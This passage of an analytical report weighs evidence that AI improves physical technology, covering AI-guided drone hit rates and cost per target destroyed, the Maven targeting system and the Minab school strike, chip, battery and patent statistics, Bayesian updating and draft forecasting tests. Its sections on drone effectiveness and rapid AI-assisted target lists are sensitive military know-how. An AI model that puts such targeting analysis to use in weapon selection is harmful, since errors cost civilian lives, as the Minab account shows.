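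Ukraine's armed forces also record missions, including unsuccessful ones, in a system called Mission Control. According to UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026), drone operators filed over three million reports of strike missions between March and the end of September. Verified hits in those months total about 1.43 million, a little under half the number of reports. This ratio is not a hit rate, because units were still adopting the system and one mission can produce several hits. But the ministry could use these records to calculate a hit rate for each type of guidance, broken down by pilot experience and level of jamming, which would be far more informative than the interviews.

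### Cost per target destroyed

An army with a limited budget needs to know what each destroyed target costs:

cost per target destroyed = price of one drone ÷ (hit rate × share of hits that destroy the target)

The Fourth Law told CSIS that its AI module costs $50 to $100, so if an ordinary FPV drone costs $500, a version with the module might cost $600. The $500 price is an assumption, as are the other prices and the shares of hits that destroy the target.

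| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Hits that destroy the target | Cost per target destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot | $500 | 15% | 40% | $8,333 |
| Skilled pilot | $500 | 40% | 40% | $3,125 |
| AI guidance | $600 | 75% | 40% | $2,000 |
| AI guidance, more expensive computer and camera | $1,000 | 75% | 40% | $3,333 |
| AI guidance, less precise hits | $600 | 75% | 20% | $4,000 |
| AI guidance, after the enemy adds decoys | $600 | 20% | 40% | $7,500 |

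At $600, the AI drone is the cheapest option per target. It would remain cheaper than using an ordinary pilot up to a price of $2,500, but cheaper than using a skilled pilot only up to about $940. CSIS found that AI guidance usually hits a tank or trench somewhere within a "reasonable radius", whereas a skilled pilot can aim for a weak point. If the AI's lower precision halves the share of its hits that destroy the target, the skilled pilot is cheaper per target destroyed, despite hitting about half as often as the AI drone.

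Decoys might fool the software more than they fool a pilot, which would cancel most of AI's advantage. Other defences affect both kinds of drone. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet"* reports Ukraine's claim to have stopped 7,225 of 7,947 Russian drones of two types in one week. If an enemy stopped AI and piloted drones equally often at that rate, every cost in the table would rise elevenfold. The AI drone would still be cheaper, at about $22,000 per target compared with $34,000 for the skilled pilot, but the army would pay more per target than it did with ordinary pilots before the defence improved.

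The calculation leaves out training and the risk to pilots. An AI drone that costs slightly more per target could still be worth buying for an army short of skilled pilots.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System gathers satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. AI models mark possible targets, and the software suggests which aircraft or missiles could strike them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The paper says this was ten times what was possible before.

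Maven almost certainly made planning faster. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. But the number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready, so software alone does not explain the tenfold increase. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That is about 340 a day, a third of the first day's rate.

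Speed does not ensure accuracy. On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The missiles hit the site planners had selected, but the planners had wrong information about what it was.

The Los Angeles Times account relies on unnamed officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation. They said the main military database still classified the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images had shown changes to the site for almost a decade. One analyst had noticed changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from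 ten people to one, and no specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that the earlier version lacked such a check, which fits Palantir's position but would also mean that staff relied on a safeguard that did not exist.

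Anthropic's Claude provided Maven's language-model functions, though it was only one part of a larger system, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but that he thought it had followed the principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that Amodei could not know this without knowing how the military had used Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has also said that humans kept the final authority. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose the school. But a person with minutes to approve a target may miss an error that a longer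 review would have caught.

One terrible mistake is not enough to establish Maven's error rate. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, asked, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" Investigators would need to know how many of the first day's targets were wrong, and how many were wrong in earlier campaigns that used slower methods.

Military effect is different again, because it depends on what the enemy can no longer do. Destroying 1,000 empty buildings might have less effect than destroying ten occupied command posts. Evidence might include Iran launching fewer missiles after the strikes than planners would have expected from a slower campaign.

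The public evidence supports only the claim that Maven produces target lists faster, which is an advance in software. It would count as an advance in weapons only if the whole system, from sensors to missiles, destroyed more of the right targets or killed fewer civilians than it did with the earlier software.

### Inference under secrecy

Armies' purchases give outsiders some evidence of which weapons work. A first order may be only an experiment, but a repeat order after months of combat suggests that the weapon works well enough for its users to want more. Ukraine has strengthened this evidence by linking purchases to combat records. Under rules announced in March 2026, it reserves 80% of its drone budget for models that have proved effective at the front and 20% for new ones, according to LB.ua's *Міноборони змінює модель закупівлі БпЛА на автоматичну на основі даних* (2026). A repeat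 order from the larger share is therefore better evidence than an order from the smaller one. Orders that allies pay for are weaker evidence, because the army does not have to give up anything else to get the drones. This applies to the 50,000 AI-guided FPVs, which Janes' source said Germany was funding.

Tender and budget documents show what governments plan to buy. In September 2026 Ukraine invited bids for radio-controlled FPVs in 269 lots, distinguished by six features, including final-approach guidance, according to LB.ua's *АОЗ оголосила закупівлю FPV-дронів на радіокеруванні для військових за ТТХ Міноборони* (2026). If the winning prices became public, comparing lots that differed only in guidance would show how much AI added to the price, but not whether the drones hit more often. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion in total for Maven and a related system, which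 shows a strong commitment to the software but does not measure its accuracy.

Wreckage can show what a weapon contained and who made it. Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer in Russia's V2U drones, and McAuliffe reports that versions from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. This is good evidence that those drones could choose targets without an operator, but it doesn't show how often they chose correctly. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the US government tried to blame Iran for the strike before fragments showed that the missile was an American Tomahawk. Those fragments cannot show how planners chose the target.

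If an enemy changes its tactics to avoid a weapon, even to its own disadvantage, it probably takes the weapon seriously. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) describes Hornet drones, which fly to an area more than 100 miles away and use AI to find vehicles there. George Barros, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, said that Ukraine's growing drone capabilities were helping to push Russian supply operations further from the front. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI, because longer range and larger numbers of drones would have a similar effect.

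Outsiders can sometimes measure accuracy from satellite images. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* describes how journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua compared where Russian glide bombs landed on two sections of the front. On one section in 2025, the bombs hit the strips of forest where troops shelter 1.3 times as often as randomly placed strikes would have. On the other in 2026, they hit them about 2 to 3.5 times as often. The sections may differ in other ways, but a soldier at the front also reported that the bombs had become much more accurate. The journalists attribute the improvement mainly to antennas that resist jamming. Russia was adding AI guidance to some of its drones in the same period, so an observer who had only the satellite images could easily have credited AI.

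## What field-wide statistics can show

Most of the results examined so far are known because a company, laboratory or army chose to publicise them, so they may not be typical. If AI tools were improving physical technology in general, whole fields should eventually progress faster than before. Field-wide statistics include ordinary projects that nobody announces, but besides any effect of AI, they also reflect everything else that changed in the same years.

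### The usual measures

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per watt | Computing done with the same electricity | Better factories and less precise arithmetic also raise it |
| Chip performance per dollar | What a buyer gets for the money | It changes with sellers' profit margins and with which chips are popular |
| Chip design time | How quickly teams finish a chip | Teams may use the time they save to attempt harder designs |
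| First-attempt success | How often the first manufactured version is good enough to sell | Harder designs fail more often |
| Battery energy density | Energy stored in a given volume | It ignores price, safety and lifetime |
| Battery price | What manufacturers of cars and storage systems pay | Tariffs, metal prices and demand affect it |
| New commercial materials | Materials that have reached customers | Companies keep recipes secret, and a small change to an alloy may or may not count |
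| Patents | Inventions that somebody wanted to protect | The invention may not work |
| Weapon development time | Time until troops can use a weapon | Averages often leave out cancelled programmes |

Battery prices have one of the longest records. According to McKerracher, in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, the average pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. The research firm BloombergNEF, which collects the figures, expected $105 in 2026, as electrive's *Bloomberg study claims battery prices will continue to fall at slower rate* (2025) reports. Instead the price rose by 5% to $117. (The firm seems to restate earlier prices for inflation, which would explain why the two figures differ by more than 5%.)

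Prices rose even though batteries had not become worse. Kothari (2026), in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the rise to trade disruption and demand for grid storage batteries. Tariffs and more local production helped to raise North American prices by 16%, while European prices fell by 4%. Market conditions also explain part of the 8% fall in 2025. Factories had too much capacity and competed hard for customers, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025).

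Prices also tend to fall as manufacturers gain experience. Our World in Data reports that the price of lithium-ion cells has fallen by an average of 18.9% with each doubling of the total capacity ever installed. If that total doubled every three years, prices would fall by almost 7% a year even without AI.

Battery energy density is less sensitive to the market. It rose from 200 watt-hours per litre in 1991 to over 700, an increase of roughly 4% a year. But it can fall even when a change benefits customers, for example when carmakers switch to lithium iron phosphate cells, which store less energy per litre but are cheaper and last longer.

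New materials and major American weapons typically take ten years or more to develop, so 2026 statistics on them mostly describe projects that began before today's AI tools existed.

### How to test for a break in the trend

An analyst can test for faster progress by fitting the earlier trend, extending it, and checking whether later results exceed it by more than the normal scatter. Where a field improves by a steady percentage each year, the logarithm of performance follows a straight line:

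ln(performance) = a + b × year + scatter

The fit should use only products designed before AI tools could have affected them. The analyst also has to allow for uncertainty about the line itself, which grows as the line extends further. With ten years of earlier data, a single later result stands out if it exceeds the line by more than:

margin = 2.3 × s × √(1 + 1/10 + d² ÷ 82.5)

Here s is the typical scatter around the line, and d is the number of years since the midpoint of the ten-year period. The factor 2.3 gives a 95% range for a line fitted to ten points, and 82.5 is the sum of the ten years' squared distances from that midpoint.

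Suppose, with invented numbers, that energy density rose by 5% a year for ten years, with a scatter of 5%, and that the rate then doubled to about 10% a year. In the third year of faster growth, d is 7.5, so the margin is 2.3 × 0.05 × √1.78, or 0.154 on the logarithmic scale, which is about 17%. The faster trend is then only 16% above the old one, which is still within the margin.

| Years after the change | Average lead over the old trend | Lead needed to stand out | Approximate chance of detection |
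|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 16% | 17% | 50% |
| 4 | 22% | 18% | 70% |
| 5 | 28% | 19% | 80% |

The analyst would therefore need about five years of data to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. A test that combined all the later years, instead of using only the latest, would do slightly better.

The delay between design and sale adds to this. If AI improved design work in 2025 and the first better products went on sale three years later, the fifth year of data would be 2032. With the ten-year delay typical of new materials, it would be 2039.

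Speed-ups take fewer years to detect in faster-moving fields. If chips normally improved by 40% a year, with a scatter of 20%, a doubling of that rate on the logarithmic scale, to 96% a year, would very probably be detectable within three years. An increase from 40% to 50% would probably take more than a decade to detect, although chip buyers would gain a great deal from it.

A break in the trend would show that something had changed, but not that AI was responsible. The evidence for AI's role would be stronger if companies that adopted AI tools early also improved earlier than their competitors.

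### Epoch AI's hardware trends

In one recent series, the performance per dollar of AI chips appears to be growing faster than before. Epoch AI calculates that it has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), dividing the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), also for Epoch AI, gave the earlier estimate of about 30% a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is about 32% a year.

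The difference probably comes from the change in method rather than a real acceleration. The earlier estimate used the release prices of leading chips, including their servers. The newer one uses the price of the chips alone and gives more weight to those that sell well. Epoch AI also compares two Nvidia chips, the P100 of 2016 and the GB300, which buyers began receiving in 2025. The GB300 has about 37 times the performance per dollar, which is also a 49% annual increase over nine years. Two chips are weak evidence, but they suggest that the recent rate is normal on this measure.

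The 2023–2025 series is also short and uneven. Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The growth rate is about 40% a year, rather than 49%, when calculated from only the first and last quarters. Twelve quarters with one major change of generation cannot establish a new long-term rate, and Epoch AI itself describes Blackwell as a continuation of the older pattern.

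The timing also makes language models an unlikely cause. Blackwell chips were already selling in late 2024, so Nvidia had finished designing them before OpenAI's team started using o3-mini on Jalapeño. Nvidia may have used older kinds of AI, but the series ends in 2025, too early for chips designed with the newest tools to affect it much.

Energy efficiency shows no acceleration either. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that leading chips were becoming 40% more efficient each year, and it gave the same rate in November 2026. Some of its other figures imply slower growth. It also puts the doubling time at 2.7 years, which is equivalent to 29% a year, and says that Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), which is equivalent to 32% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the efficiency of whole AI supercomputers grew 34% a year, almost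 entirely because of more efficient chips.

These measures count arithmetic, so they could miss better memory or faster links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and communication and would be a better guide for a chip such as Jalapeño, but it doesn't go back far enough to compare the latest growth with a long record.

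Total computing capacity is a poor measure of technical progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows the computing power of chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar grew only about 1.5-fold a year, so more than half of that growth came from higher spending.

### First-silicon success

*The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of chip engineers, reports that 5% of respondents on IC/ASIC projects (chips with fixed circuits, unlike reconfigurable FPGAs) achieved first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. This seems to be the opposite of what AI's supporters would expect. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, runs the survey with Wilson Research Group.

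First-silicon success means that a chip needed only one round of manufacturing, called a spin, between the start of the project and final production. A second spin counts as a failure whether it repairs a broken chip or improves a working one. Jalapeño, for example, would count as a failure if OpenAI puts its B0 stepping into production, even though B0 is more efficient than A0.

Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports a sample of 604 people, 320 of whom worked on IC/ASIC projects, so the 5% represents about 16 people. Even if only 200 people had answered the question in 2024, chance alone would produce a fall this large less than once in a thousand surveys. But the percentages count engineers rather than chips, and several engineers could have worked on the same project.

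The longer record is harder to interpret. *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2022) put first-silicon success at about 30% for the previous 20 years and 24% in 2022. The survey later switched from recruiting participants through industry lists to using a company that supplies qualified respondents. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* dates this change to 2024 and warns against exact comparisons with earlier years. However, the *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says its participants still came from industry lists, so it is unclear when the change happened and how well the 2024 and 2026 figures can be compared.

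Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of all participants used AI beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% had integrated it broadly into verification. Its definition of AI was wide enough to include older optimisation methods. The survey had not asked about AI before, so it can't show how much AI use grew while success fell.

Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who leads the research, cautions against looking for a single cause. Foster points out that chips now contain more processors and software and have to meet more safety and security requirements. A block can pass its own tests and still fail when it interacts with software or the power supply. The 2026 sample also included many people working on processors and AI accelerators.

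Harder designs could lower the success rate of chips even if engineers and tools were just as good. Suppose a chip succeeds only if it avoids a large number of independent, equally likely faults. Having 55% more possible faults would cut a 14.4% success rate to 5%. Having twice as many would cut it to 2%, so an actual rate of 5% would mean that engineers or tools had improved. Nobody has measured how much the number of possible faults grew, so the survey is compatible with AI having helped, having had no effect or having made matters worse.

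Inexperience is another possible explanation for the fall in first-silicon success up to 2024. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster wrote that the fall was especially sharp among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, such as carmakers and cloud providers. These companies might have done even worse without AI tools.

The Semiconductor Engineering opinion piece *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* argues that demand for AI is part of the problem because it pushes teams to deliver much more without a breakthrough in productivity. Its author, Brian Bailey, acknowledged in the comments that the survey does not identify a cause. Foster replied that specialised AI tools already save useful time in sorting and finding bugs. Foster also argues in Siemens' *The Verification Problem Is Changing. Are We Asking the Right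 Questions* (2026) that engineers often use higher productivity to take on more work. If so, AI could make a team much more capable without raising its success rate.

Schedule statistics have the same weakness. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that about two thirds of projects used to finish late, and that the share rose to 75% in the 2024 survey. Lateness is measured against a plan, so if AI saves three months but managers cut four from the schedule, a project can finish faster than it would have without AI and still be late.

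A more useful analysis would compare success rates for similar chips designed with different amounts of AI. The 2026 survey is too small for this comparison. If 9% of its 320 IC/ASIC respondents had integrated AI broadly, that would be about 29 people, and a 5% success rate would mean one or two successes among them.

### Patents and papers

Counts of papers and patents could respond to AI much sooner than product statistics, because AI can help write documents without speeding up physical tests. Stanford HAI reports that AI-related papers in the natural sciences rose by 26% in 2025 and made up 6.8% of all papers in those fields, up from less than 1% in 2010. This is good evidence that scientists are adopting AI. But a paper on a computed crystal counts as much as one on a working battery, and Stanford HAI warns that the number of papers is different from the quality of discoveries.

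If laboratories test no more materials than before and the same share of them work, doubling the number of papers will not increase the number of working materials.

The number of patents can grow in the same way. A language model makes an application cheaper to draft, and a generative model can supply many compounds to list in it. A company may also file to block competitors or impress investors. WFTV (2026) describes a related patent application from Tymeline, a start-up whose AI agents are meant to coordinate chip projects. The application appeared in October 2026, but WFTV points out that it does not show that the technology works or that the patent has been granted. The company's research papers also contain no field study showing that its methods improved chip delivery.

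Patent counts can miss real advances too, because companies and armed forces keep some inventions secret. Counting only patents that cover products on sale, or that owners still pay to renew years later, would remove many worthless applications. But any effect of AI would take years to appear in those counts, so they would lose the main advantage of patent data, which is that it gives an early sign.

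## Weighing claims and setting tests in advance

AI's effect on a whole field may take years to show up in statistics, so for now people mostly have to judge announcements one at a time. They can use Bayes' rule to work out how much each announcement should change their minds.

### Updating on a claim

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8).

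new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone initially gives a 20% probability to the claim that AI is transforming materials development, meaning that new materials reach users at least twice as fast as before. The table shows how different evidence should change that probability. All the probabilities are illustrative.

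| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company announces computed candidates | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 20.7% |
| An independent laboratory confirms a gain on a test fixed beforehand | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 60% |
| The same laboratory finds no gain | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 10% |
| No AI-designed material on the market by the end of 2026 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 19.7% |
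| None by the end of 2036 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 6.7% |

The list of candidates barely changes the belief because any company with a generative model can produce one. The laboratory test matters much more because a gain would be unlikely if the claim were false. A success would raise the belief from 20% to 60%, and a failure would lower it to 10%. The chance of success is 20% (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1), so the average belief after the test is the same as the belief before it (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%). Someone who would become more confident after a success should therefore become less confident after a failure.

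People will disagree about the probabilities. A sceptic might think that ordinary chemistry would produce the same gain 30% of the time, which cuts the likelihood ratio from 6 to 2. Both sides should therefore write down their numbers before they see the result.

Anyone weighing a claim should also allow for false reports. Suppose a result would be 60% likely if the claim were true and 0.1% likely if it were false, making it 600 times as likely if the claim is true. If 2% of projects without such a result report one anyway, through error or fraud, a report of the result is only about 29 times as likely if the claim is true. The withdrawn Toner-Rodgers paper is one reason not to assume that the rate of false reports is zero.

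The absence of a result is informative only if the result was due and outsiders would have heard of it. The Materials Genome Initiative, a US government programme, says it usually takes 25 years to bring a new material into chip manufacturing, and hopes to cut this to under five with automated experiments. Even if no chip material developed with AI were on the market in 2036, that would therefore be weaker evidence than the table suggests. A lack of news about a classified weapon is weaker evidence still, because its developers would keep a success secret.

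### Selective reporting and missing denominators

The rise from 20% to 60% is justified only if the laboratory would have published its result either way. Suppose instead that the company pays for ten such tests and announces only that at least one succeeded. If the claim is true, at least one success is almost certain. If it is false, each test still has a 10% chance of success, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, and belief should rise from 20% to 28%.

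If the company then admitted that the other nine tests had failed, the ten results together would be strong evidence against the claim. Exactly one success in ten has a 39% chance if the claim is false and a 0.16% chance if it is true. The calculation exaggerates how much less likely the claim becomes, because ten tests of one company's model are not independent, but the claim does become less likely.

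The same thing can happen across a field without anyone hiding a failure. If 20 teams test models that are no better than ordinary methods, and each has a 5% chance of a lucky result, there is a 64% chance that at least one team gets one. Journals and reporters will be more interested in the lucky results than in the rest.

Readers can seldom correct for this because they do not know how many attempts it took to produce results such as the Linköping MXenes or the best of OpenAI's changes to AMD's circuits.

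### The winner's curse

Selecting the best result also inflates the apparent gain, a problem known as the winner's curse. Suppose a laboratory measures 100 alloys that all have a true strength of 500 megapascals, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 20. The highest reading will on average be 2.5 standard deviations too high, so the laboratory would report an alloy of about 550 megapascals, a 10% improvement that does not exist. The best reading would be about 531 with 10 alloys and about 565 with 1,000, so an automated laboratory that tests more alloys with the same instruments will overstate its best result by more.

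Real alloys differ in strength. If their true strengths also have a standard deviation of 20, the readings have one of 28 (√(20² + 20²)), and the best of 100 is about 571. The share of this lead that is real, on average, is:

true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance) = 400 ÷ (400 + 400) = ½

The chosen alloy's true strength is therefore probably around 535. The laboratory has found a better alloy, but has overstated the improvement by a factor of two. It can correct this by making the alloy again and reporting only the measurements of the new samples.

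A search through computed candidates has the same weakness, because the model often overestimates the value of the candidate it ranks highest. Repeating the calculation would repeat the error, so the remedy is a physical test or a more accurate calculation.

In *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery*, Amirian, Dale and colleagues (2025) distinguish measurement noise, such as random variation in X-ray diffraction, from sampling noise, which comes from limited or biased data. They scored 63 papers on how many of seven aspects of trustworthiness each addressed, including robustness to noise, and the median was five. They chose papers that checked their models against experimental data, so papers without such data may score lower.

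### Five materials problems with a million-dollar prize

One way to prevent selective reporting is to publish the problem before anyone has a solution. In November 2026 Discovered Materials, the start-up behind Material Discovery Bench, did this with five open problems chosen with the help of university researchers. Clubic's *Une start-up promet un million de dollars pour résoudre cinq problèmes scientifiques* describes what each requires:

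- a theory of why cuprates, the copper-oxide family that includes the ceramic from 1986, superconduct
- a theory of why light changes how materials behave, especially whether they superconduct
- a numerical method for predicting the structure of the boundary between silicon and silicon dioxide, which nearly all chips contain
- a numerical method for relating a material's grains to how it conducts heat
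- a numerical method that improves on density functional theory (DFT)

The prize for the cuprate problem is $400,000, two others are worth $200,000 each and the remaining two $100,000 each, according to Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras alumni-founded AI startup offers up to $1 million*. Individuals, teams and organisations can enter, and there is no fixed deadline. Solutions must meet the scientific criteria in the rules.

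The AI agents' lack of progress in the company's own trial is weak evidence about what AI can do. Physicists have failed for decades to agree on a theory of cuprates, so even a very capable system might need more than a few days. Fernholz notes that OpenAI or Anthropic could try again with far more computing power or a newer model. News reports from the days after the announcement mention no winner.

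Advaith Sridhar, the company's co-founder, told Fernholz that problems are harder to specify in materials science than in mathematics, where a precise definition leads to a yes-or-no answer. The difficulty varies among the five problems. Judges could score a replacement for DFT by its errors on a fixed set of measured materials, with a limit on computing time. A theory of cuprates is harder to judge because several theories may fit the known data, and physicists may disagree about what counts as an explanation. Judges could request predictions from each theory for the superconducting temperatures of compounds that nobody has made, and then have a laboratory make and test them.

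Solving any of the five would be a scientific advance rather than a practical one, because none requires a manufactured product. A better version of DFT could still improve many of the AI models that propose materials.

### Forecasts about physical technology

Forecasts with fixed terms show what people expected before they knew the outcome, but few published forecasts cover whether AI will produce a better physical product. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public five questions about AI in science and AI's limitations. The question that covers materials science is about the share of papers that involve AI, which could rise without anyone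 making a better material. The experts expected that share to rise from 3% in 2022 to about 30% in 2030.

LEAP's question about drugs is a closer measure of practical advances because it is about sales. The experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. For 2040, superforecasters expected 45% and the public expected 15%. Some of the disagreement was about what "AI-discovered" means. One participant asked whether older statistical methods would count, while others assumed a broad definition. Two people who expect the same drugs could therefore give very different forecasts.

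LEAP's experts also gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2027. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts and finds that most were too cautious. Todd's own five formal forecasts covered two benchmarks in mathematics and programming, the length of tasks AI can complete, the share of work tasks done with AI's help, and AI companies' revenue. None was about a material, a chip or a weapon, so the finding that forecasters underestimated progress in software does not show that they also underestimate progress in physical technology.

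The roboticist Rodney Brooks made dated forecasts about robots, self-driving cars and space travel in 2018 and scores them every year. The Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026) reports that he thought his forecasts had held up well but had been slightly too optimistic, even though he is known for deflating hype. He had predicted that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks would appear no earlier than 2028, and in January 2026 he saw no general solution in sight. One person's forecasts are a small sample, and a good record is easier to achieve with "no earlier than" forecasts because they cannot fail if the event never happens.

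In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000. A price list is enough to check the price, but "general-purpose" needs a strict definition, or a robot that has learned two simple gestures might qualify. Brooks complains that companies have similarly loosened the definition of "self-driving", which used to mean that a car needs no human driver at all.

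IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, surveyed experts on twelve military technologies. The experts expected the United States, Russia and China to be able to use all twelve on the battlefield by 2040. A weapon can be usable without being better than the one it replaces, and without AI having contributed to it. LEAP has since surveyed its panel on robotics and on security and geopolitics, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

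### Three draft questions

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) requires each forecasting question to state the exact conditions for an answer, the date, the source that will settle it and how precise the answer must be. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) rejects questions with phrases such as "improve performance" unless they include something measurable. Even specialists can get this wrong. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after a critic found an error in the framing of a question that depended on people's later judgements rather than on an observable event.

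Some existing rules are worth copying. After researchers claimed in July 2023 that a compound called LK-99 superconducted at room temperature, the prediction market Kalshi offered a contract on the claim, *SUPERCON*. Its rules accepted only peer-reviewed research in highly ranked journals and excluded research from the institutions of the researchers who made the claim.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) ran a prize for materials with better conductivity. According to American-Made Challenges' *Official Stage 2 Rules* (2022), the prize aimed to find and reward "affordable breakthroughs". DOE explained that affordability should depend on how a material competes with existing conductors over more than ten years. It also had to replace the minimum weight for test samples with minimum dimensions.

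The three yes-or-no questions below apply these lessons. The answer to each is yes only if the result meets every condition in its column.

| | Materials | Chips | Military technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required result | A capacitor with an AI-proposed ceramic is on sale and stores at least 20% more charge in the same volume | AI-assisted versions of ten circuit blocks use at least 10% less energy per task on average | AI-guided drones destroy at least 1.5 times as many targets per dollar |
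| Baseline | The best capacitor on sale with the same voltage and temperature ratings | Versions by equally experienced engineers with current commercial tools but no language models | Fibre-optic drones flown by experienced pilots |
| Measure | Charge at full rated voltage after 1,000 hours at 125 °C, at no higher a price per unit of charge | Energy measured on finished chips at the same speed, with no increase in area | Targets destroyed, divided by the price of every drone launched |
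| Judge | An accredited laboratory that buys the parts from an ordinary distributor | A laboratory with no financial tie to either team | A test office that neither buys nor sells the drones |
| Date | 31 December 2035 | 31 December 2029 | 31 December 2028 |
| AI's contribution | The ceramic is not on a list of candidates that outside chemists sealed before seeing the AI's proposals | Engineers draw lots to decide who may use language models | The drones also achieve the 1.5-fold gain over the same drones with the AI switched off |

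A capacitor maker could game the materials question by making the ceramic layers thinner. Halving their thickness doubles the charge each layer stores and makes room for twice as many layers, so the capacitor stores roughly four times as much without any new material. The judge should cut the capacitors open and compare only those with equally thick layers. The date allows for the 7.5 years a material takes on average to get from the design stage to the market. Forecasters who want an earlier answer could ask the same question about capacitors from a pilot line by the end of 2030, leaving out the price.

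In the chip question, a company could pick blocks on which its tool does well, or compare it with a human team that made little effort. To prevent this, the judge should draw the ten blocks at random from a published list before work begins, give both teams the same number of weeks, and pay the winner a bonus. The 10% threshold is low, equal to about three months of progress at the usual 40% a year. But the gain would have to be measured on manufactured chips and averaged over all ten blocks, including any that AI made worse.

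Drone makers might ask for targets that software recognises easily, or leave out drones lost to jamming before the AI took over. The test should count every launch, and an opposing team should choose the jamming and decoys and earn money for each drone it stops. Each kind of drone needs about 200 launches. With that many, if both kinds cost the same and destroyed a target in a fifth of their launches, the AI drones would lead by a factor of 1.5 or more by chance only about 2% of the time. If a government classifies the results, the question should be void, because answering no would treat secret results as a failure.

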